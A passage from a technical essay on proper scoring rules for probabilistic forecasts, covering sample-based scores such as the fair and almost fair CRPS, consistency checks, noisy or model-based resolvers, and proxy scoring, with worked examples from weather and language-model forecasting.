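The same scarcity of outcomes affects training. Suppose a model can recognise a group of similar questions but can't distinguish between the questions within it. The group has m training questions, each with true probability p. The report that earns the best Brier score on them is the share that happened to resolve yes, which typically misses p by √(p(1 − p)/m). On new questions from the same group, the expected regret is

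p(1 − p)/m.

With 100 training questions whose true probability is 50%, the model is typically five percentage points off, and its expected regret is 0.0025. The training score doesn't reveal this error, because the false report beats the honest one by the same 0.0025 on average on the training questions. The report that scores best on that sample has shifted away from the true probability, but in a random direction, and the error shrinks with more data.

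Turtel and colleagues trained on 7,076 questions, which would provide about 100 outcomes for each of 70 groups. A large language model can distinguish far more groups than that. In the extreme case, it recognises every question individually and gets its best training score by memorising the answers and reporting 0% or 100%. If it is equally certain on new questions of the same kind, its expected Brier score on them is 2p(1 − p), twice that of an honest forecaster.

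*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports severe overfitting when a model sees questions again after learning their outcomes, so its training uses each question once, in date order. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying difficulty "noisiness-sparsity", because each outcome is partly luck and there are few similar events to average out that luck.

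*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* isolates the effect of luck with school arithmetic problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. In one condition, the reward compared the model's answer with the correct number. In another, the program used the correct number as the percentage chance that a coin flip would give 100 rather than 0, and rewarded the model for being close to the result. A third condition rewarded only the right format. The coin-flip condition ran twice with different flips. One run learned almost as well as the model trained on correct numbers, while the other ended up closer to the model that learned only the format. These results suggest that the luck of the outcomes can matter a great deal, though two runs can't show how often training fails this way.

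For real events, the thesis replaced outcomes with Polymarket prices, which are usually much closer to the true probability than a 0 or a 1. Using prices could also reduce the sample needed for detection. If the differences between honest forecasts and market prices average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a uniform one-point shift would be detectable after about 400 questions, before any of them resolve. An average of zero is a strong assumption. A model with information the market lacks will honestly differ from the market price, and a model trained on prices will learn the market's biases.

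### Checks that need no outcomes

A tester can also look for contradictions between a model's forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces ten such checks based on the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. Other checks cover "and", "or" and conditional probabilities.

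To put all ten on one scale, they treat the forecasts as prices at which the model will bet, and calculate the profit an opponent could guarantee. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, which they use as the threshold for a failure. For 50% and 51%, it is about 0.0001. The profit is roughly the square of the discrepancy, so small contradictions produce very small values.

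Measuring the discrepancies themselves is more sensitive. If a model adds d to every forecast, its probabilities for an event and its opposite will add up to 1 + 2d. Outcomes don't affect this sum, so the only noise is the model's own inconsistency. In Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a GPT-5.1 forecaster with news search had a mean squared error of 0.047 on this check, which corresponds to totals that typically miss 100% by about 22 percentage points. Even so, about 470 pairs of questions would reveal a uniform shift of one percentage point, compared with 10,000 resolved questions for the direct test against outcomes. This assumes that the misses would otherwise average zero, because a habit of saying yes too readily would look the same as a deliberate shift.

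How consistent current models appear depends heavily on how the tester asks. OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of the opposite-event checks in the 2024 tests, and the GPT-5.1 forecaster's misses were even larger when a question had several possible outcomes. Yet *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-5 satisfied the opposite-event rule almost perfectly, and most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two consistency scores. The results probably differ because the poor ones come from separate queries, in which the model can't see its other answers, while *LLM-as-a-Prophet* scores outcomes that belong to a single event.

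More accurate forecasters tend to be more consistent. Across the models in the 2024 tests, failures on one conditional-probability check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on one question set and 0.71 on another. This is partly because stronger models do better on both measures. For the opposite-event check, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, so some checks are weak indicators of accuracy.

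Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. For example, a model that always answers 50% passes the opposite-event and rewording checks. Yuan and colleagues tried moving each group of forecasts to the nearest consistent set, which removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking an untrained language model to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method trains a smaller model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. It reduced violations by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, which suggests that most of the gain came from the evidence in the reasoning rather than from consistency.

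### What a coherent distortion leaves unseen

Each additional check rules out more kinds of distortion. Suppose a model moves every forecast halfway towards 50%. A belief of 70% becomes 60%, and the 30% belief in the opposite event becomes 40%. These reports still add up to 100%, so they pass the opposite-event check. But if three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the reports become 50%, 40% and 35%, which add up to 125%.

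*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a test that covers every coherence rule at once. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a set of forecasts fits some probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets against the forecasts guarantees a profit. A computer can search for such a combination efficiently. If none exists, no other coherence test on the same forecasts can find a fault.

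A model's forecasts can all fit a single probability distribution that differs from the one the model believes. In the three-candidate race, a model could report 60%, 25% and 15%, and derive every related forecast from those numbers: the chance that the favourite loses, the chance that one of the other two wins, and the chance of each policy that depends on the winner. It would pass every check even though it overstated the favourite's chance by ten points. A model that treated the election as already decided would also pass.

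These checks therefore easily catch a uniform increase in every forecast without using outcomes, but they can't detect a consistent bias towards one version of the future. Detecting that bias requires outcomes from separate events. With the direct test, it would take about 100 independent races to detect ten-point overstatements of favourites near 50%, and asking more questions about a single race would still give the tester only one result.

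## Is a score still proper when the forecast is a handful of samples?

Some forecasting models never state a probability. A weather model may produce one possible version of tomorrow's weather each time it runs, and the set of these samples, called an ensemble, is its forecast. A tester can also ask a language model the same yes/no question many times and count the answers. Scoring the resulting proportion with a strictly proper rule does not, in general, reward honest sampling.

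### Averaging yes/no samples

Suppose a forecaster believes p and produces m independent samples, each of which is "yes" with probability q. Honest sampling means q = p. If k of the samples are "yes", the scorer treats k/m as the forecast and applies the Brier score. The average of k/m is q, but it varies from one set of samples to the next with variance q(1 − q)/m, which adds to the expected squared error:

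expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + q(1 − q)/m.

The last term is largest at q = 50% and vanishes at 0 and 100%, so the forecaster can reduce it by sampling more extremely than it believes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best sampling probability,

q = (mp − 1/2)/(m − 1),

capped at 0 and 1. For a belief of 70%, this is 90% with two samples and 72% with ten. With two samples, honest sampling has an expected score of 0.315 and sampling at 90% has one of 0.295. With a single sample, the best policy is always to give the likelier answer. The expected reward is then just the probability given to what happened, the improper rule in Neyman's example of sun, cloud and rain.

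The best sampling probability can differ from the forecaster's belief. Resolving more questions does not remove this gap, but taking more samples per question shrinks it. With m samples, the gap is at most 1/(2m), and the gain over honest sampling is at most 1/(4m(m + 1)). For ten samples, these limits are 5 percentage points and 0.0023. For fifty samples, they are 1 percentage point and 0.0001.

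Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the score is for. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2015), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, distinguish the forecast derived from a finite ensemble from the distribution that produced the samples. If the model's probability for an event is 70%, a user who sees only the average of two samples gets a better expected Brier score when the model samples the event at 90%. But the samples are then no longer realistic scenarios, and anyone who draws a thousand of them will estimate about 90% instead of 70%.

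### The fair correction

To reward honest sampling, the scorer can subtract an estimate of the extra term. There are m(m − 1) ways to pick a first and a second sample, and each pick is "yes" then "no" with probability q(1 − q). The number of such picks in the actual set is k(m − k). So k(m − k)/(m(m − 1)) equals q(1 − q) on average, and dividing by m gives the correction:

fair Brier score = (k/m − Y)² − k(m − k)/(m²(m − 1)).

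The fair Brier score for m samples has expected value p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the probability of the event and q is the probability that each sample predicts it. This is the same expected value as for a stated probability q, and it holds for any m of at least two. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) develops the general theory of such scores, which favour ensembles whose members behave as if they came from the same distribution as the outcome.

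With two samples, the fair score is 0 if both are right, 1 if both are wrong, and 0 if they disagree, whatever the outcome. Disagreement therefore always gets a perfect score, but a forecaster that samples independently cannot choose to disagree. At a belief of p = 70%, honest samples disagree 42% of the time and are both wrong 21% of the time, so the average score is 0.21, which is p(1 − p).

The same method lets language models use the Brier score when no one can compute their probabilities. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, describe a model that predicts several words at once as a single list of numbers and can only produce samples. They draw two samples, add a point for each that matches the real text, and subtract a point if the two match each other. On average, the result equals a Brier score in which higher is better. On conventional models,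 where log loss is also available, a metric built from this estimate had a correlation of −0.97 with log loss (one rises as the other falls).

*this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a small model that chooses among options, uses the correction in training. Some of its training data record only which option an environment rewarded. The training program estimates the Brier reward from several choices drawn from the model, comparing distinct pairs of draws to avoid the finite-sample bias.

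### The continuous ranked probability score

For a numerical quantity, such as a temperature, the forecaster implicitly answers a yes/no question at every threshold: will the value be at or below x? The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all these answers:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of a value at or below x, y is the outcome, and the second term is 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. An equivalent formula suits samples better:

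CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first part is the average distance from the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, without which the best forecast would put everything on the median.

With m samples x₁, …, xₘ, the standard estimate replaces both averages with averages over the samples:

standard CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) ΣΣ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

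The double sum runs over m² pairs, but m of those pairs compare a sample with itself and contribute nothing. The estimate therefore gives only (m − 1)/m of the credit due for spread. The fair version, which Ferro (2008) and two colleagues had already defined, divides by the number of real pairs:

fair CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m(m − 1))) ΣΣ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

### Too little spread or too much

Suppose the outcome follows a standard normal distribution, N(0,1), and the model draws independent samples from a normal distribution with the right centre and standard deviation σ. Writing c for (m − 1)/m, the expected standard CRPS is

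(√(2(1 + σ²)) − cσ)/√π,

which is lowest when σ² = c²/(2 − c²). With full credit for spread (c = 1), the best σ would be the honest value of 1. With two samples, c is ½ and the best σ is 0.38, so the score favours an ensemble with little more than a third of the true spread.

The log score has the opposite problem, because it rewards sampling more widely than the truth. It needs a probability density, which is often obtained by fitting a normal curve to the samples. Five honest samples will sometimes fall close together by chance, making the fitted curve too narrow, and the log score then imposes a huge penalty if the outcome lies outside it. Wider sampling reduces this risk. Siegert and colleagues derive the expected score as a function of ensemble size m, and their formula implies that the best σ is √((m − 1)/(m − 3)). With three samples or fewer, the expected penalty is infinite.

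| Samples | Best σ, standard CRPS | Best σ, log score of a fitted normal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | none |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Two strictly proper rules, given the same five samples, bias a model in opposite directions, so a designer cannot correct for the bias just by knowing that the ensemble is small.

The bias also distorts comparisons between models. Siegert and colleagues scored 30 years of European summer temperature forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Under the uncorrected log score, a forecast made of 29 temperatures from other years' records scored better than ten samples from the physical model. Under their corrected score, the physical model scored better at every ensemble size. Their correction is exact only if the samples come from a normal distribution, whereas the fair CRPS doesn't assume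 any particular distribution.

The log score's bias grows quickly with the number of quantities forecast together. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (Leutbecher and Baran, 2024) shows that an honest ensemble of n members forecasting d quantities receives an expected penalty of about d(d + 3)/(4n) when n is large. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 takes about 100 members for one quantity and 4,500 for twelve. The paper's corrected score gave nearly the same result across ECMWF ensembles of 8 to 100 members, even though real weather is only roughly normal.

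### Why the samples must be independent

The fair CRPS treats the distance between two samples as evidence of how widely the model's distribution is spread. That inference fails if the model chooses the samples together. With two samples, the fair CRPS simplifies to

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|),

which is exactly zero whenever the outcome lies between them. For an outcome from N(0,1), an honest independent pair has an expected fair CRPS of 1/√π, or about 0.56. A pair that is always −10 and +10 scores almost exactly 0, because the outcome practically never falls outside that range. A useless forecast thus gets a nearly perfect score.

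If the model instead tossed a separate coin for each sample to choose between −10 and +10, half the pairs would land on the same side and score about 10. The average score would be 5, a fitting penalty for such a bad forecast. Each sample on its own has the same distribution in both cases, so the coordinated pair avoids the penalty only because its two samples always land on opposite sides.

The standard CRPS doesn't have this loophole. It treats the two samples as a forecast that gives half the probability to each, and it scores the coordinated pair at 5. A forecaster that chooses both values together does best under the standard score by giving the 25th and 75th percentiles of its belief, about −0.67 and +0.67, which is a sensible summary. The standard score therefore suits a forecaster that chooses its samples together, while the fair score suits one that draws them independently. Separate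 runs of a language model on the same prompt are independent draws, but a model that lists ten samples in one answer can choose each based on the earlier ones.

It isn't enough for the samples to be interchangeable. Shuffling −10 and +10 at random makes the two positions statistically identical, but the pair still scores 0. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* deals with a case where the samples aren't even interchangeable.

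That study, from 2024, compared a 10-member benchmark with 200-member ensembles. The fair CRPS did not apply to the larger ensembles because their members were not interchangeable, so the study replaced each set of 200 with ten of its percentiles and used the standard score. This probably favors the larger ensembles, because ten well-placed percentiles avoid most of the penalty that ten random members incur, which is 10% of the score for a normally distributed outcome.

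### A network whose ensemble members interact

Training can lead a model to exploit this loophole without anyone intending it. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) studies post-processing, in which a second model corrects the systematic errors of a weather ensemble. Some of these methods adjust each member using information from all the others, so the adjusted members depend on one another even if the original ones did not.

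Roberts works out a simple case by hand. The simulated forecasts are already reliable, so an ideal correction would not change them. The correction may rescale the ensemble's mean and stretch or shrink each member's distance from that mean. With three members, the stretch that minimises the expected fair CRPS makes the spread 2.45 times the typical error of the ensemble mean, whereas a reliable ensemble has a ratio of 1. The expected score improves from 0.564 to 0.446 even though the forecast gets worse. With ten members the ratio is 1.24, and with 100 it is 1.02. With two members there is no optimal stretch, because stretching further always improves the expected score.

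Minimising the standard CRPS in the same three-member example keeps the ratio at 1, but the members' variance across cases is then only 69% of that of real outcomes. Altering a good forecast can improve either score, though here optimising the fair score does more damage.

The second test used a real neural network, a transformer that passes information between ensemble members. Roberts trained it with the fair CRPS to correct ECMWF forecasts of weekly average temperature up to six weeks ahead, using data from 1959 to 2017 for training and later years for evaluation. Roberts trained one version on nine members at a time and another on three picked at random. For comparison, Roberts built a second network that processes each member separately and passes information only between the weeks of that member's forecast.

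| Network | Members in training | Ratio of spread to error |
|---|---|---|
| Members interact | 3 | 2.8 |
| Members interact | 9 | 1.2 |
| Members separate | 3 or 9 | about 1 |

The interacting network trained on three members had by far the best fair CRPS, although its spread and errors were about ten times those of the uncorrected forecasts. The nine-member version also scored slightly better than the separate-member network. Once average biases were removed, its forecasts for weeks two to six looked clearly better than the uncorrected ones. When Roberts applied the same network to 100-member ensembles, its forecasts looked worse than the uncorrected ones.

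The 100-member test had only 24 starting dates, against 288 for the nine-member test, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. But the reversal agrees with the calculation, and the excessive spread appeared independently of it. Here, ordinary training reached a shifted optimum. Comparing the spread with the actual errors exposed the shift, as did changing the number of members. Testing on new years did not, because the score was wrong in the same way on new data.

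Keeping the members separate solved the problem but improved the forecasts only modestly. Most of the improvement came from correcting average temperatures, and apart from that correction, the first week's forecasts became slightly worse. Roberts presents the network as a proof of concept. A fair score designed for interacting members might also solve the problem, but Ferro's theory shows that such scores exist only for some kinds of dependence.

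### The almost fair score

Even with independent members, the fair CRPS has flat spots that can cause problems in training. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (*AIFS-CRPS*, 2024) point out that if every member but one equals the outcome, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. Similarly, in the yes/no version, one stray "yes" among m samples adds no penalty when the outcome is "no".

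*DLESyM-Ocean* (Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a model of the upper ocean and sea ice, shows that the problem is wider. If the highest of an ensemble's m members lies above the outcome, moving it up by one unit adds 1/m to the average distance from the outcome and 1/m to the credit for spread. The two cancel, so the score on that occasion does not penalize the move.

Over many outcomes, these flat spots do not shift the optimum for independent samples. A model that samples too widely will sometimes put all its members on the same side, far from the outcome, and pay for it. But a training step sees only a few cases, and weather models often train with low-precision arithmetic, which makes exact ties more likely. The ECMWF team therefore introduced the almost fair CRPS, a mixture of the two scores:

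almost fair CRPS = α · fair CRPS + (1 − α) · standard CRPS.

They set α to 0.95. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) uses the same value, as did Espinosa's team in a related score. The 5% weight on the standard score pulls every stray member slightly towards the outcome. With two members, this pull is one-fortieth as strong as the pull from the distance term alone.

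The mixture reintroduces a little of the standard score's bias. In the normal example, the best σ is 0.95 with two members and 0.98 with four, instead of 1. Under the standard score, the best σ with two members is 0.38.

The almost fair score does little to stop coordinated samples from beating honest, independent ones. The pair at −10 and +10 now scores 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, while an honest independent pair has an expected score of 0.58. The best coordinated pair is at about −2.24 and +2.24 and scores 0.065. In Roberts's three-member calculation, switching to the almost fair score reduces the ratio of spread to error only from 2.45 to 2.30. With two members, a best answer now exists, but its ratio of spread to error is 7.6.

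AIFS-CRPS avoids the loophole by using a separate copy of the network to produce each member during training. Each copy has its own random noise and exchanges no information with the others. The coarser version trained with four members, and the finer one with only two to save computing time. After training, users can generate any number of members. For forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, the model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times. Two samples per case are therefore enough to train a strong forecaster, provided they are independent and the score corrects for the number of samples.

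### Errors in how the samples fit together

A weather sample is a whole map, but AIFS-CRPS scores it one location at a time. A model can get the distribution right at every location and still produce unrealistic maps. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel illustrate this with simulated waves whose starting point is random. At any single location, long and short waves have the same distribution of heights, so a forecast with the wrong wavelength gets the same fair CRPS as one with the right wavelength, and its regret is zero.

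They then trained two versions of the weather model, one with the usual score and one with a score that assessed broad patterns and fine detail separately. The two versions had almost identical forecast scores, but forecasts from the one trained with the usual score had too much fine-scale variation.

Another remedy is the energy score, which extends the CRPS by replacing the distance between two numbers with the distance between two whole maps. Like the CRPS, it has standard and fair versions and needs independent samples. Shao and colleagues train their language model on the fair version with eight samples per step, and also sample the target to reduce noise.

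*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) compares the almost fair CRPS with two energy scores, one for the whole globe and one for small neighbourhoods. Overall accuracy was similar, though in the tropics the neighbourhood score did somewhat better and the global one somewhat worse. The neighbourhood score may not be strictly proper, because two forecasts can agree within every neighbourhood but differ in how distant regions vary together. The paper therefore adds the global score with a weight of 0.1. The combination is strictly proper, but only this small part penalises errors in long-range patterns, so such errors add little to the training loss.

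## What happens when outcomes are noisy, estimated or judged by a model?

A score compares a forecast with the recorded outcome, and whoever or whatever records it (the resolver) can make mistakes. Suppose a resolver records the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not the event happened. If the forecaster believes p, the chance that the record says "yes" is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

When a strictly proper rule is applied to recorded outcomes, the best report is the probability that the event will be recorded as having happened. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the event happened, a forecaster that believes 90% gets its best expected score by reporting 82%, and one that believes 1% by reporting 10.8%. Collecting more questions doesn't help, because the recording errors change which report is best.

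The resolver may make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. Let a be the chance that it misses an event that happened, and b the chance that it records one that didn't. The best report is then b + (1 − a − b)p. If the resolver misses a fifth of all events but never records one that didn't happen, the best report is 0.8p. A reader who knows both rates can recover p by subtracting b from the report and dividing by 1 − a − b, which turns 82% back into 90%.

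### Correcting the score

The designer can instead change the score so that honesty is best again. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, do this with a method from research on training classifiers with mislabelled data. They look for two payments, R(r, 1) for a recorded "yes" and R(r, 0) for a recorded "no", whose average over the resolver's mistakes equals the score against the truth:

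(1 − a) · R(r, 1) + a · R(r, 0) = S(r, 1)

b · R(r, 1) + (1 − b) · R(r, 0) = S(r, 0).

The solution is

R(r, 1) = [(1 − b) · S(r, 1) − a · S(r, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

R(r, 0) = [(1 − a) · S(r, 0) − b · S(r, 1)] / (1 − a − b).

With the 10% resolver and the negative Brier score, a report of 90% receives 0.09 if the recorded outcome is "yes" and −0.91 if it is "no". When the event really happened, the average is 0.9 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.91 = −0.01, the same as with an error-free record. The score of 0.09 is higher than a perfect Brier score of 0, which makes up for the times when the record is wrong.

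The correction makes scores noisier. For forecasts near 50%, the variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a − b)², or about 1.56 with the 10% resolver. Detecting a uniform five-point distortion from paired scores then takes 2,500 questions instead of 1,600. With a 40% error rate, the factor is 25. At 50%, the record contains no information and the formula divides by zero.

### When the error rates are only estimated

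Suppose the resolver errs at rate e in both directions, but the designer assumes a rate of h. The best report under the corrected score is

p + (e − h)(1 − 2p)/(1 − 2h),

capped at 0 and 1. If the true rate is 10% and the designer assumes 8%, a belief of 90% becomes 88.1%. If the designer assumes 12%, it becomes 92.1%, and any belief above 97.5% becomes 100%. With the log score, overcorrecting is more dangerous. For those same beliefs above 97.5%, the expected reward grows without limit as the report approaches 100%. A designer who is unsure of the rate should therefore err on the low side.

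A designer can estimate the error rate by checking some resolutions by hand. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, an expert re-resolved 100 questions and found four errors, which gives an estimated rate of 4.9% and a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. If the designer assumed 4.9% and the true rate was 9.8%, a belief of 95% would still be reported as 90%. Checking 1,000 questions would narrow the interval to about 1.3 points either side, but would take more than 200 hours at the reported average of 13 minutes per question. Two of the four errors were questions that should have been cancelled, and a correction for wrong yes/no answers doesn't cover those.

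Liu and colleagues also handle the case where nobody knows the outcomes. They use other forecasters' reports as a noisy substitute for the outcome and estimate its error rates from those reports. This requires similar questions, forecasters whose information is independent given the true outcome, and a designer who knows whether "yes" or "no" is more common. Without that last fact, the designer couldn't distinguish an honest crowd from one that always reported 1 − p when it believed p. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the scores reflected true accuracy better than those of earlier methods that work without outcomes.

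### Scoring against a substitute for the outcome

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, wanted to score forecasts immediately, including forecasts on questions that take years to resolve. They replace the outcome with a proxy, which is some other estimate of the event's probability, and penalise the squared difference between the report and the proxy. The expected penalty is

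(r − average of the proxy)² + variance of the proxy.

The forecaster controls only the first term, so the rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy's average equals the true probability. The proxy can still be very noisy on individual questions. An actual outcome is such a proxy, since it is always 0 or 1 but averages p. The 10% resolver fails the condition because its records average 0.1 + 0.8p.

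Witkowski and colleagues built their proxy by averaging a crowd's forecasts and pushing the average away from 50%, so that 70% became 84%. They tested it on 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 geopolitical questions. Scores against the proxy predicted a forecaster's accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores against real outcomes did.

They acknowledge that any such proxy will be slightly biased, but argue that forecasters would have to know the bias to exploit it. This is less reassuring for a trained model, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned more reward. If a proxy is consistently three points too high on questions about elections, the model's election forecasts will drift upwards whether or not the model knows about the bias.

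Proxies can still be worthwhile if they remove enough noise. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* repeated its coin-flip version of school arithmetic with several random seeds. Models rewarded on the flips solved about 65% of problems, compared with 75% for models rewarded on the true numbers and 67.5% for those rewarded only for format. After training with Polymarket prices as the proxy, small Qwen models averaged log scores of about −0.3 to −0.4 against those prices, while the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. But because the test used the same kind of proxy as the training, the Qwen models may have scored well by imitating the market's errors rather than by forecasting better. An attempt to train on real outcomes produced models that answered 50% to every question. That attempt used different questions and tools, and according to a note added in October 2026,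 the way the training rescaled rewards weakens the outcome-based results.

### Comparing a forecast with a set of observations

Climate models don't try to predict the weather on a particular day. A tester compares the whole distribution of, say, simulated yearly maximum temperatures with the observed ones. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, ask which measures of distance between distributions, called divergences, are safe for this purpose. Let G be the true distribution, and let Ĝₖ give equal weight to each of k observations drawn from it. A divergence d is k-proper if

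average of d(G, Ĝₖ) ≤ average of d(F, Ĝₖ)

for every G and every alternative forecast F. In other words, the truth must do best on average when the tester has only k observations.

Any proper score yields a divergence that passes for every k. The divergence is the average score of F on the observations minus the average score Ĝₖ would get on them, where lower scores are better. This is the regret of F when Ĝₖ is treated as the truth. The forecast doesn't affect the second term, and properness means that G minimises the expected value of the first. For the CRPS, the divergence is the squared gap between the cumulative distributions of F and Ĝₖ, integrated over all thresholds.

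Several popular distances fail. The table shows average distances from a single observation, so lower is better.

| Distance | Truth | False forecast | Truth's average | False forecast's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area between cumulative curves (Wasserstein) | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Always ½ | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Largest gap between the curves (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
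| Hellinger, which compares square roots of probabilities | 25% chance | 10% chance | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The Wasserstein distance fails because it adds up absolute gaps. At each threshold, the forecast that minimises the average absolute gap is the median of the observed share, not its mean. With one observation, the share is either 0 or 1, so the best forecast puts all its probability on the median outcome. The CRPS squares the gaps, which makes the mean share the best forecast at each threshold.

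In simulations by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues with k observations in each comparison, a forecast of k evenly spaced points scored better than the true distribution under the Wasserstein distance for every k up to 25. A similar forecast did so under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for k up to 5. All three distances become proper as k goes to infinity. In their study of 15 climate models, each comparison used 30 yearly maxima from one of 154 areas of Europe. Adding more areas would have made the average distance more precise, but it would not have brought an improper distance any closer to proper.

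### A score that a network has to learn

For complicated data such as images, a forecaster can supply samples but can't write down a distribution, and no simple formula measures how far the samples are from the truth. Wei, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Elicitation*, let a neural network estimate the distance. They use f-divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q‖p) = ∫ p(x) · f(q(x)/p(x)) dx,

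where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The designer doesn't know p or q, but the divergence also equals the largest possible value of

average of t(x) under q − average of f†(t(x)) under p,

over all functions t, where f† is a companion function calculated from f. Samples are enough to estimate both averages, and the network searches for the best t. The forecaster then receives a constant minus c times the estimated divergence between the reported samples and a set of true ones.

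Wei and colleagues call such a payment (δ, ε)-proper if, with probability at least 1 − δ, altering the samples gains no more than ε per sample over honesty. They prove that if the estimated divergence is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, the payment is (2δ, 2cε)-proper. The true divergence is zero for honest samples and can't be negative for altered ones, so when both estimates are accurate to within ε, the honest estimate is at most ε and the altered one is at least −ε. Misreporting therefore gains at most 2cε, and the chance that either estimate fails is at most 2δ.

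The theorem assumes that the forecaster believes its samples come from the same distribution as the true ones. To bound the estimation error, Wei and colleagues also assume that the ratio of the two densities stays between fixed positive limits, that the best t is smooth, and that f is smooth and strongly curved over the relevant range. With n samples, the error then shrinks at a rate between n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/4), depending on how rich a set of functions the network searches, so a tenfold reduction takes between 100 and 10,000 times as many samples. Their bound for deep networks also depends on the number of dimensions, and when the data has hundreds of dimensions, the bound hardly shrinks as the number of samples grows.

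This theorem limits only the gain from misreporting, but the same argument can also limit the size of the misreport. If the altered samples have true divergence D, their estimate is at least D − ε, so they can score better than honest samples only if D is at most 2ε. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard inequality then limits the change in any event's probability to √ε, so an ε of 0.01 allows a shift of up to 10 percentage points. This bound holds only for misreports that satisfy the assumptions, and it does not establish whether the honest report is the best one or only close to it. Wei and colleagues list strict truthfulness as an open problem.

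Their experiments show that the payment detects crude misreports. With 1,000 pairs of simulated values, honest reports scored 1.36 (the theoretical value was 1.30), and reports with added random shifts scored 1.08. Adding noise to images also generally lowered the score, but those tests used a fixed function instead of the learned one. A model trained on the payment would tend to exploit the estimator's errors, and none of the misreports tested was designed to do that.

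Estimation error doesn't always weaken the guarantee that honesty is optimal. Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, considers two people who answer the same set of similar questions, with no known outcomes. The payment measures how informative one person's answers are about the other's. Shannon mutual information can't be estimated without bias from finitely many questions, but some measures that are polynomials in the answer probabilities can. Four yes/no questions are enough to estimate one such measure. Honesty is then exactly optimal, because noise that averages to zero doesn't change the expected payment. The guarantee requires each person to use the same strategy on every question, and someone who swaps every "yes" and "no" earns as much as an honest reporter.

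### Language models as resolvers

Automated training needs thousands of resolved questions, so developers increasingly leave the resolving to language models. Error rates vary widely:

- The four errors in 100 mentioned above came from a system of Gemini 3 Pro agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 breaking ties.
- Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three small or older models the same search results on 1,189 questions from the American exchange Kalshi. Each was right 81 to 82% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 83%.
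- *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy for GPT-4o on Polymarket questions, compared with 98.2% for answers proposed by people.
- Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The models agreed with the final ruling 71 to 90% of the time.

These figures come from questions of very different difficulty, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. Adding models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In Kota's test, when DeepSeek V3 was wrong, Llama 3.3 was also wrong 77% of the time. Letting the models discuss their answers reduced accuracy to 76%, because confident but mistaken models persuaded the others.

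Keeping only the answers on which all three models agreed with high confidence raised accuracy to 97.9% but dropped 53% of the questions. This filtering is useful for settling markets, but it can introduce a new bias in training, because there is often clearer evidence that an event happened than that it didn't. If a filter keeps 60% of true "yes" outcomes and 40% of true "no" outcomes, a forecaster that believes an event has a 50% chance does best by reporting 60%, even if every remaining record is correct.

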